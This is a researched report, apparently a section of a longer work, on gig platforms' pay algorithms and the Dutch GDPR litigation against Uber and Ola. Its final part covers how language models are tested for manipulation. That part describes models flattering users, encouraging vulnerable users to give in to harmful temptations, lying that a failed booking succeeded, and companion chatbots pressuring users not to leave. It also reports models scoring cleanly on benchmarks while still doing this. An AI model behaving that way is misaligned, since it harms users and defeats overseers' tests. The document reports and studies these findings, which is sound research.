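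Lyft's ride targets show the gap more clearly because Lyft put their purpose in writing. It typically set the number of rides needed for a guarantee at the 80th percentile for the region. Lyft wrote in an internal document that a high target "encourages drivers to work more hours" and that only about 20% of drivers might reach it. The government quoted the document, but it objected to how Lyft described the payment and did not charge Lyft over the targets themselves. Under the settlement, Lyft could keep the same targets if it explained clearly what drivers would receive.

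According to OnLabor, Instacart and the delivery company DoorDash were also criticized for using tips towards base pay, but Amazon stood out for how it misrepresented the practice. KQED reported in 2019 that DoorDash defended its own version as transparent. Disclosing the practice can remove the deception without changing the worker's pay.

US law also bans unfair practices, even if they mislead nobody. To use that rule against a truthful prompt, the FTC would have to show that the prompt caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm. It would need evidence of what drivers did because of the prompt, not just proof that Uber had designed it to keep them on the road. The agency could demand the results of any experiments Uber had run.

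## The Amsterdam cases over Uber's and Ola's algorithms

European data protection law lets a driver challenge a platform without showing that it misled her or cost her money. She can object that software alone made a serious decision about her, or that the company never explained the decision. Drivers from several countries have taken these complaints to Dutch courts since 2020, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam and its Indian rival Ola also controlled British drivers' data from the Netherlands. They have won orders for explanations of automated decisions, and in August 2026 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for deactivating accounts automatically. Neither the orders nor the fine settled whether Uber personalises pay, which is at issue in a collective claim filed in September 2026.

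### What the drivers asked for and what they got in 2021

In July 2020 four British drivers went to court for access to their data and an explanation of Uber's algorithms. DutchNews.nl's *UK taxi drivers take Uber to court for access to personal details* (2020) reported that their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), alleged that Uber kept secret profiles classifying drivers' performance, with electronic tags for things like late arrivals. By March 2021, when the district court ruled, the union and Worker Info Exchange were supporting three cases: this one, a similar one against Ola, and one for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, described the cases in Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights* as "nothing more than subject access requests".

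Besides copies of their files, the drivers asked about their profiles and tags, the passenger feedback behind their ratings, and two Uber systems, upfront pricing and batched matching. Upfront pricing sets a fare before the trip. Batched matching collects the ride requests and free drivers in an area over a few seconds and pairs them as a group, so the nearest driver does not always get the job. Drivers also asked Ola about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys.

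The companies argued that the drivers were abusing their access rights because the drivers and their union also wanted evidence for other lawsuits. The court disagreed and held that people may request their data simply because it is being processed, whatever else they plan to do with it, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The EU Court of Justice later took the same view in the case of a patient who wanted his dental records because he suspected bad treatment, a ruling that the Leiden law professor Zwenne (2023) summarises in *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG*. This matters for anyone who wants to pool workers' data, since pooled data is usually meant to be used against the company.

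Uber won on most of the substantive issues in the first round. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 summary of the ruling, the court found a request for all personal data too general. It ordered Uber to show drivers their individual ratings, without identifying passengers, but refused the requests about profiles, tags and upfront pricing. It did not accept that the matching system affected drivers seriously enough to count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In the deactivation case, it accepted Uber's account that employees had reviewed the decisions.

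Ola had to disclose more. Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information* records that the company had to provide the information used to create a driver's earning profile and fraud score. Ola also had to explain the main criteria its software used to deduct money from drivers' earnings. The court classed those deductions as automated decisions, and Ekker told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, no court had previously made such a finding about workers.

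A deduction is easier to recognise as a serious decision than a match, because the driver can see the missing money. She never learns about the trips that the matching software sent to someone else, though over a year they may be worth far more than the deduction. Under this approach, it is harder for a driver to prove that she is entitled to information about a system when she can see less of how it affects her.

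In a separate case, Uber failed to appear and the court ordered it by default to reinstate six drivers and pay them compensation. International Employment Lawyer's *Uber contest Dutch judgment reinstating drivers* reported that Uber would contest the judgment. The judgment reveals little about Uber's software because the court did not hear Uber's side.

### The April 2023 appeal

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of this in three linked judgments. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) lists the five processes that the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

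This classification decided whether drivers were owed an explanation. Lawyers disagree about which automated decisions the right to an explanation in Article 15 covers. The court held that drivers could demand one only if software alone had made the decision and the decision had legal or similarly serious effects. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) argues that the wording also allows a broader reading, under which people could request explanations of software that only assisted a human decision. Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020. Under the court's narrower reading, a company can avoid explaining an influential algorithm by having an employee make the final decision, provided the employee really makes it.

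#### Whether a person had decided

In defending its deactivations, Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków investigated by hand whenever its software flagged possible fraud. The drivers had no contact with this team. They received messages announcing a final decision, and most gave no details of what the driver had allegedly done, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

The court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, there were no examples of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. The team in Kraków may still have opened the files, but Uber could not show that doing so made a difference.

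Uber could have tried to show that its reviewers exercised real judgment by reporting how often they overruled the software. A low rate would be ambiguous, though, because reviewers would also rarely overrule accurate software. A more informative test would be to add fake alerts about innocent drivers to the queue and count how many the reviewers rejected.

#### What Uber and Ola had to explain

The court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight "at an aggregate level". The explanation had to be full enough for a driver to understand the reasons and challenge the decision. Foodinho's weights for its couriers' scores in Florence are roughly the kind of information the court required.

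Aggregate weights can obscure large effects on individual drivers. Suppose past refusals change pay by 20% for one driver in ten and have no effect on the rest. The average effect is 2%, and a driver reading that figure would reasonably conclude that her refusals hardly mattered, even if she were one of the drivers affected. She needs to know how much her refusals changed her own pay.

Uber also had to disclose its internal profiles of drivers and the tags attached to them, TaxiPoint reported. According to WageIndicator, the court ruled that a PDF does not count as the machine-readable copy that Article 20 requires. This mattered to drivers who wanted to pool their records, because copying hundreds of trips out of a PDF is tedious.

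The drivers did not win everything. The court rejected one driver's request.

#### Why trade secrecy failed

Uber and Ola argued that explaining their algorithms would reveal trade secrets. Dutch law allows a company to refuse an access request to protect the rights of others, including its own trade secrets, but only as far as refusal is necessary and proportionate. The companies had used this exception to withhold everything. The court held that this was neither necessary nor proportionate, because they could give drivers partial information and still protect their secrets.

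The argument had some merit. If Uber published the exact threshold at which a detour triggers a fraud alert, a dishonest driver could stay just below it. A competitor could also benefit from knowing how Uber prices a trip. But neither concern justifies refusing to tell a driver who has lost her income that detours were the reason. The court protected the details that would help a cheat or a rival and required enough disclosure for an honest driver to defend herself.

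It left Uber, however, to decide in the first instance where the line between the two should fall.

### The penalty payments

The April order covered drivers who had lost their accounts. Two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal, complained that Uber still had not given them a proper explanation. On 5 October 2023 the district court agreed and found that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, the €584,000 represents 146 days of non-compliance.

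According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the union's account of the ruling, Uber gave the drivers more information about the review in Kraków, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the software's part in the decisions. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge refused to cap the penalty payments and wrote that Uber may have been "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. The union is a party to the dispute, but the sum and the reason for it match the neutral summary in Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

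Two and a half years after the first ruling, and six months after winning on appeal, drivers still could not see how the software had reached its conclusions. This matters more to researchers than the size of the penalty, because a right to an explanation produces evidence only if the company complies, and the people who receive the explanation cannot easily tell whether it is complete.

### The EU Court of Justice on explanations and secrets

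In 2025 the EU Court of Justice addressed what an explanation of an automated decision must contain and how trade secrets are to be protected. The case, C-203/22, arose outside gig work, when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how its software had reached the result, and the agency claimed trade secrecy.

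The court ruled on 27 February that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of their personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much a change in their data would have affected the result.

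That suggestion is very close to what a driver needs. From such an explanation, she might learn that she was offered £8 and would have been offered the same amount if she had refused half as many trips last month. This would answer the question about personalised pay for that offer, which a list of aggregate weights would not.

The court held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting it may see. National law cannot automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is involved. This closes part of the gap left by the Amsterdam ruling, because the company no longer decides alone what to withhold, and a judge can examine the pricing software even if drivers can't.

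The EU's Court of Justice had also made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employee at the lender may formally refuse the loan, but the score has already largely determined the outcome. A fraud score that staff nearly always follow might count for the same reason.

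### The fine of August 2026

On 21 August 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, had fined Uber €824,990,000. The fine was the second-largest ever issued under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta. The Dutch authority investigated because it is the lead regulator for companies with their European headquarters in the Netherlands.

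The case began in France, where 171 Uber drivers complained to the regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The regulator passed the matter on. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If reviews stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were locked out.

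The regulator found that Uber had violated Article 22 by making these decisions automatically, and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and the violations have stopped. (Gore-Langton gives 2020 to 2022.) Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and that software alone no longer deactivates anyone permanently.

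The fine concerns deactivation, not pay. The regulator made no finding on how Uber prices trips, whether two drivers get different offers for the same job, or whether the app manipulates drivers. A report that Uber was fined for its "algorithm" can easily suggest otherwise, especially because the collective claim over pay followed within weeks.

The fine is also not final. According to the EDPB's notice of 8 October 2026, Uber has appealed and no court has yet given a final decision. Even if the fine stands, the money will go to the Dutch state and not to the drivers who lost their accounts.

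Two earlier fines resulted from the French drivers' complaints. In December 2023 the regulator fined Uber €10 million for offering drivers the guide to their data only in English, among other failures of transparency (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). In 2024 it fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards, and Uber is appealing that fine too.

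### The collective claim

WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, brought the claim over pay. It sent Uber a formal warning letter in November 2025, according to *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), a notice from the European trade union federation ETUC. The foundation filed its case in Amsterdam in September 2026. The claim covers anyone who has completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or Britain.

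The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, a reprint of a Guardian article, puts the number of drivers the case concerns, rather than the number who have joined, at about 241,000. Dutch law on collective actions normally includes residents of the Netherlands unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in.

The official extract from the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, makes three accusations:

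- Uber's software decides what drivers earn and which trips they are offered, without human involvement and in breach of Article 22.
- Uber trains machine-learning systems on drivers' personal data for this purpose, without a valid legal basis and without telling drivers enough about it.
- From August 2021 to November 2023, Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards.

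The foundation says the first practice relies on intrusive and opaque profiling, and compares it to permanent surveillance at work. It also says drivers cannot tell how their behaviour affects their pay. Drivers quoted in the press go further. Mohammed Shirwa, who drives in Rotterdam, believes the algorithm learns what each person is willing to accept: "It knows you need the job." Others said Uber had offered different drivers different pay for the same job, or had offered less for a return trip after a long journey because it knew the driver would not want to drive home empty.

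The offer for a return trip can be ordinary or personalised. If every driver near the airport gets the same low offer for a trip back to the city, Uber is paying less where cars are plentiful. If a driver who lives near the airport gets £30 for the trip and one who has just arrived from the city gets £22, Uber is using what it knows about the second driver's journey. One could test for personalisation by comparing the offers made to a local driver and a visiting driver waiting in the same place, over enough trips to rule out chance.

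WIE International wants Uber to stop making these decisions and using drivers' data for them, and to destroy the data it has processed for its pricing and allocation models. It also wants declarations that Uber broke the law and compensation for lost income, stress and loss of control over personal data. As another basis for payment, it asks the court to order Uber to hand over what it gained at drivers' expense, or its profits from the practice.

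#### The size of the alleged loss

The economics consultancy Oxera estimated the lost income for the foundation, using trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests.

| | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the data whose hourly earnings fell | 48% | 66.7% |
| Their average loss per year | €7,508 | £5,337 |
| Their average loss per hour, after inflation | €7.15 | £3.44 |

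The annual and hourly figures cover only the drivers who lost income, and more than half of the Dutch drivers in the data did not. If the other drivers had earned the same as before, the average loss across all drivers would be about €3,600 in the Netherlands and £3,560 in Britain. Some of them probably earned more, which would make the average loss smaller and could even turn it into a gain. Richardson correctly says the figures apply to "affected" drivers, but the article's headline leaves out that word and says that UK drivers claim a £5,300 income reduction.

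An average that includes only drivers whose pay fell will also always show a loss. Suppose a new pay system had no effect on average and drivers' hourly pay went up or down by a few euros from one year to the next. About half would show a fall, and their average loss could look substantial. The Dutch 48% is what one would expect in that case. The British two-thirds is harder to explain by chance and is in the same direction as the Oxford study's result, although both rely on volunteers.

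Oxera calls its findings provisional. The foundation commissioned them, and a litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the case in return for up to 25% of drivers' compensation. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, but Uber will want to see how Oxera calculated what drivers would have earned otherwise.

### Targeting trips and targeting pay

Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations. It denies adjusting the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour, and says it does not use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalise pay. It says fares depend on real-time information about the trip, such as its duration and destination.

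The claimants' supporters cite this alongside a remark by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the company could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based on their preferences or on "behavioural patterns that they're showing us". The Irish Examiner dates the remark to 2023, but it closely resembles what he told investors in February 2024, on a call about the 2023 results, and may be the same statement.

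Khosrowshahi's remark and the denial can both be true, because he was talking about which trips a driver is sent, while the denial concerns what each trip pays. Suppose the app has two trips of equal length to assign, one paying £8 and the other £12, whichever driver takes them. Amir has accepted £8 trips in the past and Beth has refused them. If the app uses that history to send Amir the £8 trip and Beth the £12 trip, neither price depends on the driver, but Amir still earns a third less than Beth because of his past behaviour.

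Tests that put two drivers' phones side by side would miss this, because they compare offers for the same trip, and here neither driver sees the trips offered to the other. Uber may also have harmless reasons for matching drivers and trips this way. A driver who always refuses airport runs is better off not being offered them, and a passenger waits less if the first driver asked accepts. The outcome for Amir depends on whether the software gives him trips he prefers or trips that nobody else will take.

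The claim wisely covers the allocation of trips as well as pay. A court that looked only at prices could accept Uber's denial in full and still not know whether drivers' earnings depended on their behaviour.

### What the claimants have to prove

The claimants start from a strong position on the first accusation. The Court of Appeal has already treated price-setting and ride assignment as automated decisions, though in cases about access to information, not compensation. The burden of proof also favors them. Dutch law normally requires whoever makes a claim to prove it, but the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate their compliance. Zwenne explains that in a collective case against Facebook in March 2023, the Amsterdam district court concluded that Facebook had to prove its processing was lawful, partly because Facebook held most of the facts.

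The claimants may not need to show that pay is personalised. Article 22 applies to automated decisions about a person that use personal data and seriously affect her. A driver's location is personal data, and Uber acknowledges that the distance to the pickup affects what she earns. Uber could answer that a formula based on distance is hardly profiling, and that a driver who sees an offer and can refuse it has not been subjected to a decision that seriously affects her. A single offer that is a pound too low is trivial, so the claimants would have to persuade the court to consider all of a driver's offers together, because together they determine her income.

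Uber's other likely defence is that it needs automated decisions to perform its contracts with drivers, which is one of the exceptions in Article 22. In the Facebook case, the court interpreted a similar provision strictly. It asked whether Facebook could provide a social network profile without using people's data for advertising, and nothing suggested that it couldn't. Uber paid drivers by distance and time for years, so it would struggle to show that dynamic pay is necessary. Automatic matching is easier to defend, since no human dispatcher could pair thousands of drivers and passengers every minute. Even then, drivers would be entitled to have a person review a decision.

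The claim is weakest on compensation. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if the breach caused them damage, though the damage need not be serious. WIE International's *Participation Agreement* defines a driver's financial loss as the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned without dynamic pay.

Whether that is the right comparison depends on which breach the court finds. If Article 22 forbids Uber to set pay by software, the lawful alternative is something like the old rate card, and the foundation's definition makes sense. If Uber's only failing was to explain the system badly, the lawful alternative is the same system with a better explanation. Drivers might then have earned the same amount, and their financial loss would be zero even if dynamic pay had cut their income by thousands.

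Stress and loss of control vary from person to person, and in October 2023 the Amsterdam district court held that non-material losses were not similar enough to be handled together in a collective action, although financial losses could be. It is also disputed whether an organisation may claim compensation for people who have not asked it to. The GDPR clearly allows an organisation to claim on a person's instruction, which is probably why the participation agreement contains one.

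### Evidence that could decide it

Uber's denial is specific enough to check, most simply against a list of every input to its pricing software. If the list includes a driver's acceptance rate, the denial is probably false. If it doesn't, the denial is more credible but still unproven, because a harmless-looking input such as "driver segment" might have been calculated from past acceptances.

A replay would get around this problem. A court-appointed expert could run 10,000 past offers through the version of the software that produced them and confirm that it gives the original prices. The expert would then swap each driver's history for someone else's, keep the trip, time and location the same, and run the software again. Any price changes would show how much history affected each driver's offers. If there were none, Uber's software did not personalise those offers by history, whatever its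 inputs were called. The same test on the matching software would show whether Amir's record brings him the cheaper trips. Under C-203/22, a judge can examine material like this without passing Uber's secrets to drivers or competitors.

Logs of offers are the next best evidence. Oxera's estimate relies on completed trips, but Uber's servers should also have records of the offers that drivers refused or never answered.

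To establish how much drivers lost, the court would need to compare earnings in markets that switched to dynamic pay at different times. A replay or a log of offers would not be enough. Uber has the switch dates and the earnings data. If Uber first tried the system on a random group of drivers, the results of that trial would be even better evidence.

The foundation demands that Uber destroy the personal data it processed for its models. This could prevent a replay and any calculation of individual losses, because both need that data. The court would have to make sure that a copy survived until both were finished.

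None of this will happen soon. Other organisations have at least three months to file competing claims, and the court must then decide whether the case is admissible and who should lead it before it considers what Uber did. The Platform Work Directive may require platforms to disclose some of the same information sooner in countries that have put it into law.

### How a company can break the rules without manipulating anyone

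The 2026 fine shows how little this branch of law depends on influence. Suppose Uber's software correctly identified a driver who took long detours to run up fares, and locked his account without a person looking at the case. The lack of human review would breach his rights under Article 22, just as it breached those of an innocent driver, even though the decision was right and nobody had tried to change his behaviour with a prompt or a game.

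The reverse is also possible. A manager could notice from a driver's record that she is behind on her car payments and offer her less because she can't afford to refuse. If the manager really made the decision, Article 22 would not apply, although other parts of the GDPR might. Most people would still call this exploitation, and it would count as manipulation on some definitions.

Court cases are therefore most useful for establishing that a practice exists and that a company failed to disclose it. They can also show that a decision depended on data about an individual. Courts don't usually examine whether the practice changed what the person did, because they don't need to know that to find a breach. A judge could find that Uber set pay unlawfully for five years without hearing any evidence that a driver worked longer as a result.

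A message like the one that told Josh Streeter he was $10 short of $330 would probably fall outside Article 22, because asking a driver to keep driving is not a decision that seriously affects him. But there may be an exception when software singles people out because they are vulnerable. Zwenne's examples of decisions with serious effects include advertising an online casino to gambling addicts, who are also free to ignore the message. A log-off prompt aimed at drivers whom the software had identified as short of rent money would be similar. To bring a legal case over such a prompt, a driver would first have to find out why the software had picked her.

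## How language models are tested for manipulation

A chatbot is easier to test than a driver app. A researcher can open an account without a licence or a car, send the same message a thousand times and keep every reply. If the model's weights are public, she can also retrain it. But to find out whether a manipulative reply works, researchers have to measure what people do after reading it, which is as hard for chatbots as it was for Uber's messages.

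### Scoring a model's replies

The easiest tests to run send a model a fixed set of prompts and score its answers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts meant to draw out "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own intentions. The researchers wrote some by hand and generated the rest with language models. The prompts cover six categories. In user retention, the chatbot tries to foster a friendship with the user, for instance by answering as if it were human. In sneaking, it changes the meaning of a text the user asked it to summarise or rephrase. The other four are sycophancy, bias towards the developer's own brand, posing as a person, and producing harmful content.

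Kran and colleagues ran the prompts on 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and had three language models judge every reply. On average, 48% of the replies contained the dark pattern being tested. Sneaking (79%) and user retention (77%) were the most common, and sycophancy (13%) was the least common. The overall rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

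The researchers designed the prompts to provoke these replies, so the 48% does not estimate how often ordinary users meet them. The figure also includes harmful content, which mostly shows whether a model will help a user do wrong, not whether it manipulates the user. The judges were biased too. Gemini, for example, rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. The researchers also could not test the hidden instructions that companies add to a model in their products, and those instructions may matter more than the model itself.

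The paper also claims that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but the scores cannot show that. GPT-4 favoured its maker on 64% of the relevant prompts and Mistral 7B on 1%. A model might favour its maker simply because its training text mentions that company more often. To prove design, an investigator would need evidence like the emails in the Amazon Flex case.

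Some developers test how well a model can manipulate rather than how often it does. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from MakeMeSay, a game in which one model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword. The first model can't say the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of the older Grok 3 Mini, while its predecessor, Grok 4, won 13%. xAI calls the game "particularly simple" and concludes from the poor result that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the game has no human player and a model that plays it badly could still be good at persuading a lonely person to keep talking.

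In a more informative test from the same document, xAI took questions from real conversations, added one of two opposing opinions to each, and compared the replies. For example, a question about UFO sightings would include the opinion that aliens are real in one version and that they aren't in the other. Grok 4.20's replies differed substantially in 35% of these pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. Since only the stated opinion changed, this is direct evidence that replies depend on the individual, although a different reply is not always manipulative.

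### What a model learns from users' approval

A fixed set of prompts can miss a model that manipulates only certain people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could produce such a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even for its time. Language models, mostly the original version of the same model, played its users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it to favour replies that got a thumbs up, then collected new ratings and repeated the process.

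In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. It learned this because treating the two groups differently earned the most approval, though nobody had instructed it to tell them apart.

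Behaviour this selective is easy to overlook. Suppose a model gives harmful advice to 2% of its users. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of it, and would need to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A standard benchmark can do even worse, because its prompts may not resemble anything the vulnerable users would write. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored the same as before training.

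The researchers' attempts to prevent the problem sometimes made it harder to see. Adding ordinary safety training data barely reduced the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. In another task, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

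The study had no real users. The researchers decided how vulnerable people would react and included clues to their vulnerability in the descriptions, although the models still targeted these people when the clues didn't mention gullibility. The study therefore shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show that any product does this. Another study from the same period, which Williams and colleagues cite, offers some support from real people. In that study, models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

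Models have changed far more since 2024 than some of the tests have. xAI still measures sycophancy partly with a method from the 2023 paper that the two sycophancy tests here come from. Grok 4.20 changed its answer to suit a misleading user only 4% of the time, but on this evidence a low score is a poor guide to how a model treats the few users who are vulnerable.

### Counting attempts and measuring success

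Google DeepMind has used experiments on people to measure how often a model tries to manipulate them and how often it succeeds. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and gave each a question about public policy, investing or health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, on half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent facts.

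To count attempts, the researchers had a language model check every reply in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate and in 8.8% when they had not.

To measure success, they asked people to rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot crossed the midpoint.

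| Topic | Read cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model attempted manipulation more than three times as often when instructed to, but it won over only about 3 percentage points more people, a difference that could be chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the number of attempts is a poor guide to success, so testers have to measure both. Their evidence comes from public policy alone, because they did not count attempts on the other two topics. On health, the share of people who switched rose from 41% to 55% under the same instruction, a difference too large to put down to chance.

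People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

The gap between the cards and the chatbot does not measure manipulation either. A chatbot can answer questions and respond to objections, so it may persuade more people with honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". No participant talked to a Gemini without a hidden goal, so the experiment cannot show how much the ordinary product changes people's minds. The nearest evidence comes from simulated conversations in which Gemini only had to help a user decide, and 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative technique. But when Gemini was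 told to manipulate, the figure was 64.5% with simulated users, about twice the rate with real people, so simulations may not reliably show how often Gemini uses these techniques with real people.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. After reading the cards on public policy, 12% gave part of their bonus to a related cause, compared with about 15% after either kind of conversation. That difference could also be due to chance. On investing, 52% staked a bonus on their chosen strategy after reading the cards, and 60% to 62% did so after talking to Gemini. The sums were a few dollars at most and the investment funds were fictional, because the researchers could not ethically put anyone's savings at risk.

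The count of attempts also depends on a judge that was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones. When experts reviewed a few of the difficult replies, they agreed with the judge barely more often than would be expected by chance. The exact figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore doubtful, but the difference between them is more trustworthy because the same judge scored both sets of replies.

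Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its model only on British volunteers therefore learns little about its effect on Indian users.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The closest counterpart to Uber's log-off prompt comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Most sell subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they gain when people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether users say goodbye before leaving. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

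The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional pressure to stay. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used such pressure.

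These farewells came from a sock-puppet audit, not from real users, although the paper's summary calls them "1,200 real farewells". The audit shows how the apps treat a newcomer after a short chat. The researchers began each conversation afresh, so the apps had little history to use, and the practice evidently does not need a profile of the user. The audit is weaker evidence that the companies intended the practice. Users create the characters on Character.ai, for instance, so a clingy reply may come from a persona that another user wrote. De Freitas and his co-authors take Flourish's clean record as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour, which is plausible but rests on one app.

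#### How long people stayed

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited American adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. They then told each participant to say goodbye, and the chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The results cover 1,161 people. Outsiders had no similar experiment for Uber's prompt.

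| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed |
|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words, and refuses to let go | 63 seconds |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", fits the number of messages people sent, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60, while the time they stayed rose about sixfold at most. The most effective reply, the hint, was one of the less common in the audit. If each tactic worked as well in the apps as in the laboratory, a typical manipulative reply would add about 40 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for the hint.

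The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely, so part of the extra time was spent saying goodbye again.

Participants were paid, and they left when the study told them to, after a single conversation. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year may find it much harder to leave. The experiment also did not follow people afterwards, so it cannot show whether the tactics increase use over weeks or months. They might reduce it, since people who saw manipulative farewells in a later experiment were more inclined to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others.

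### What developers must show

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a threshold called a critical capability level. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that severe additional harm could reasonably be expected. The company describes the threshold as exploratory and treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody uses the model to harm others. A companion app that pressures its own customers to stay a minute longer would fall well short of this threshold.

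The framework requires tests before a new frontier model's first release, with "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may be nearing the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such test, an earlier and smaller version of the experiment with cards and conversations. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company found no significant difference in how much the two changed people's beliefs or behaviour. It concluded that the new model was not close to the alert threshold.

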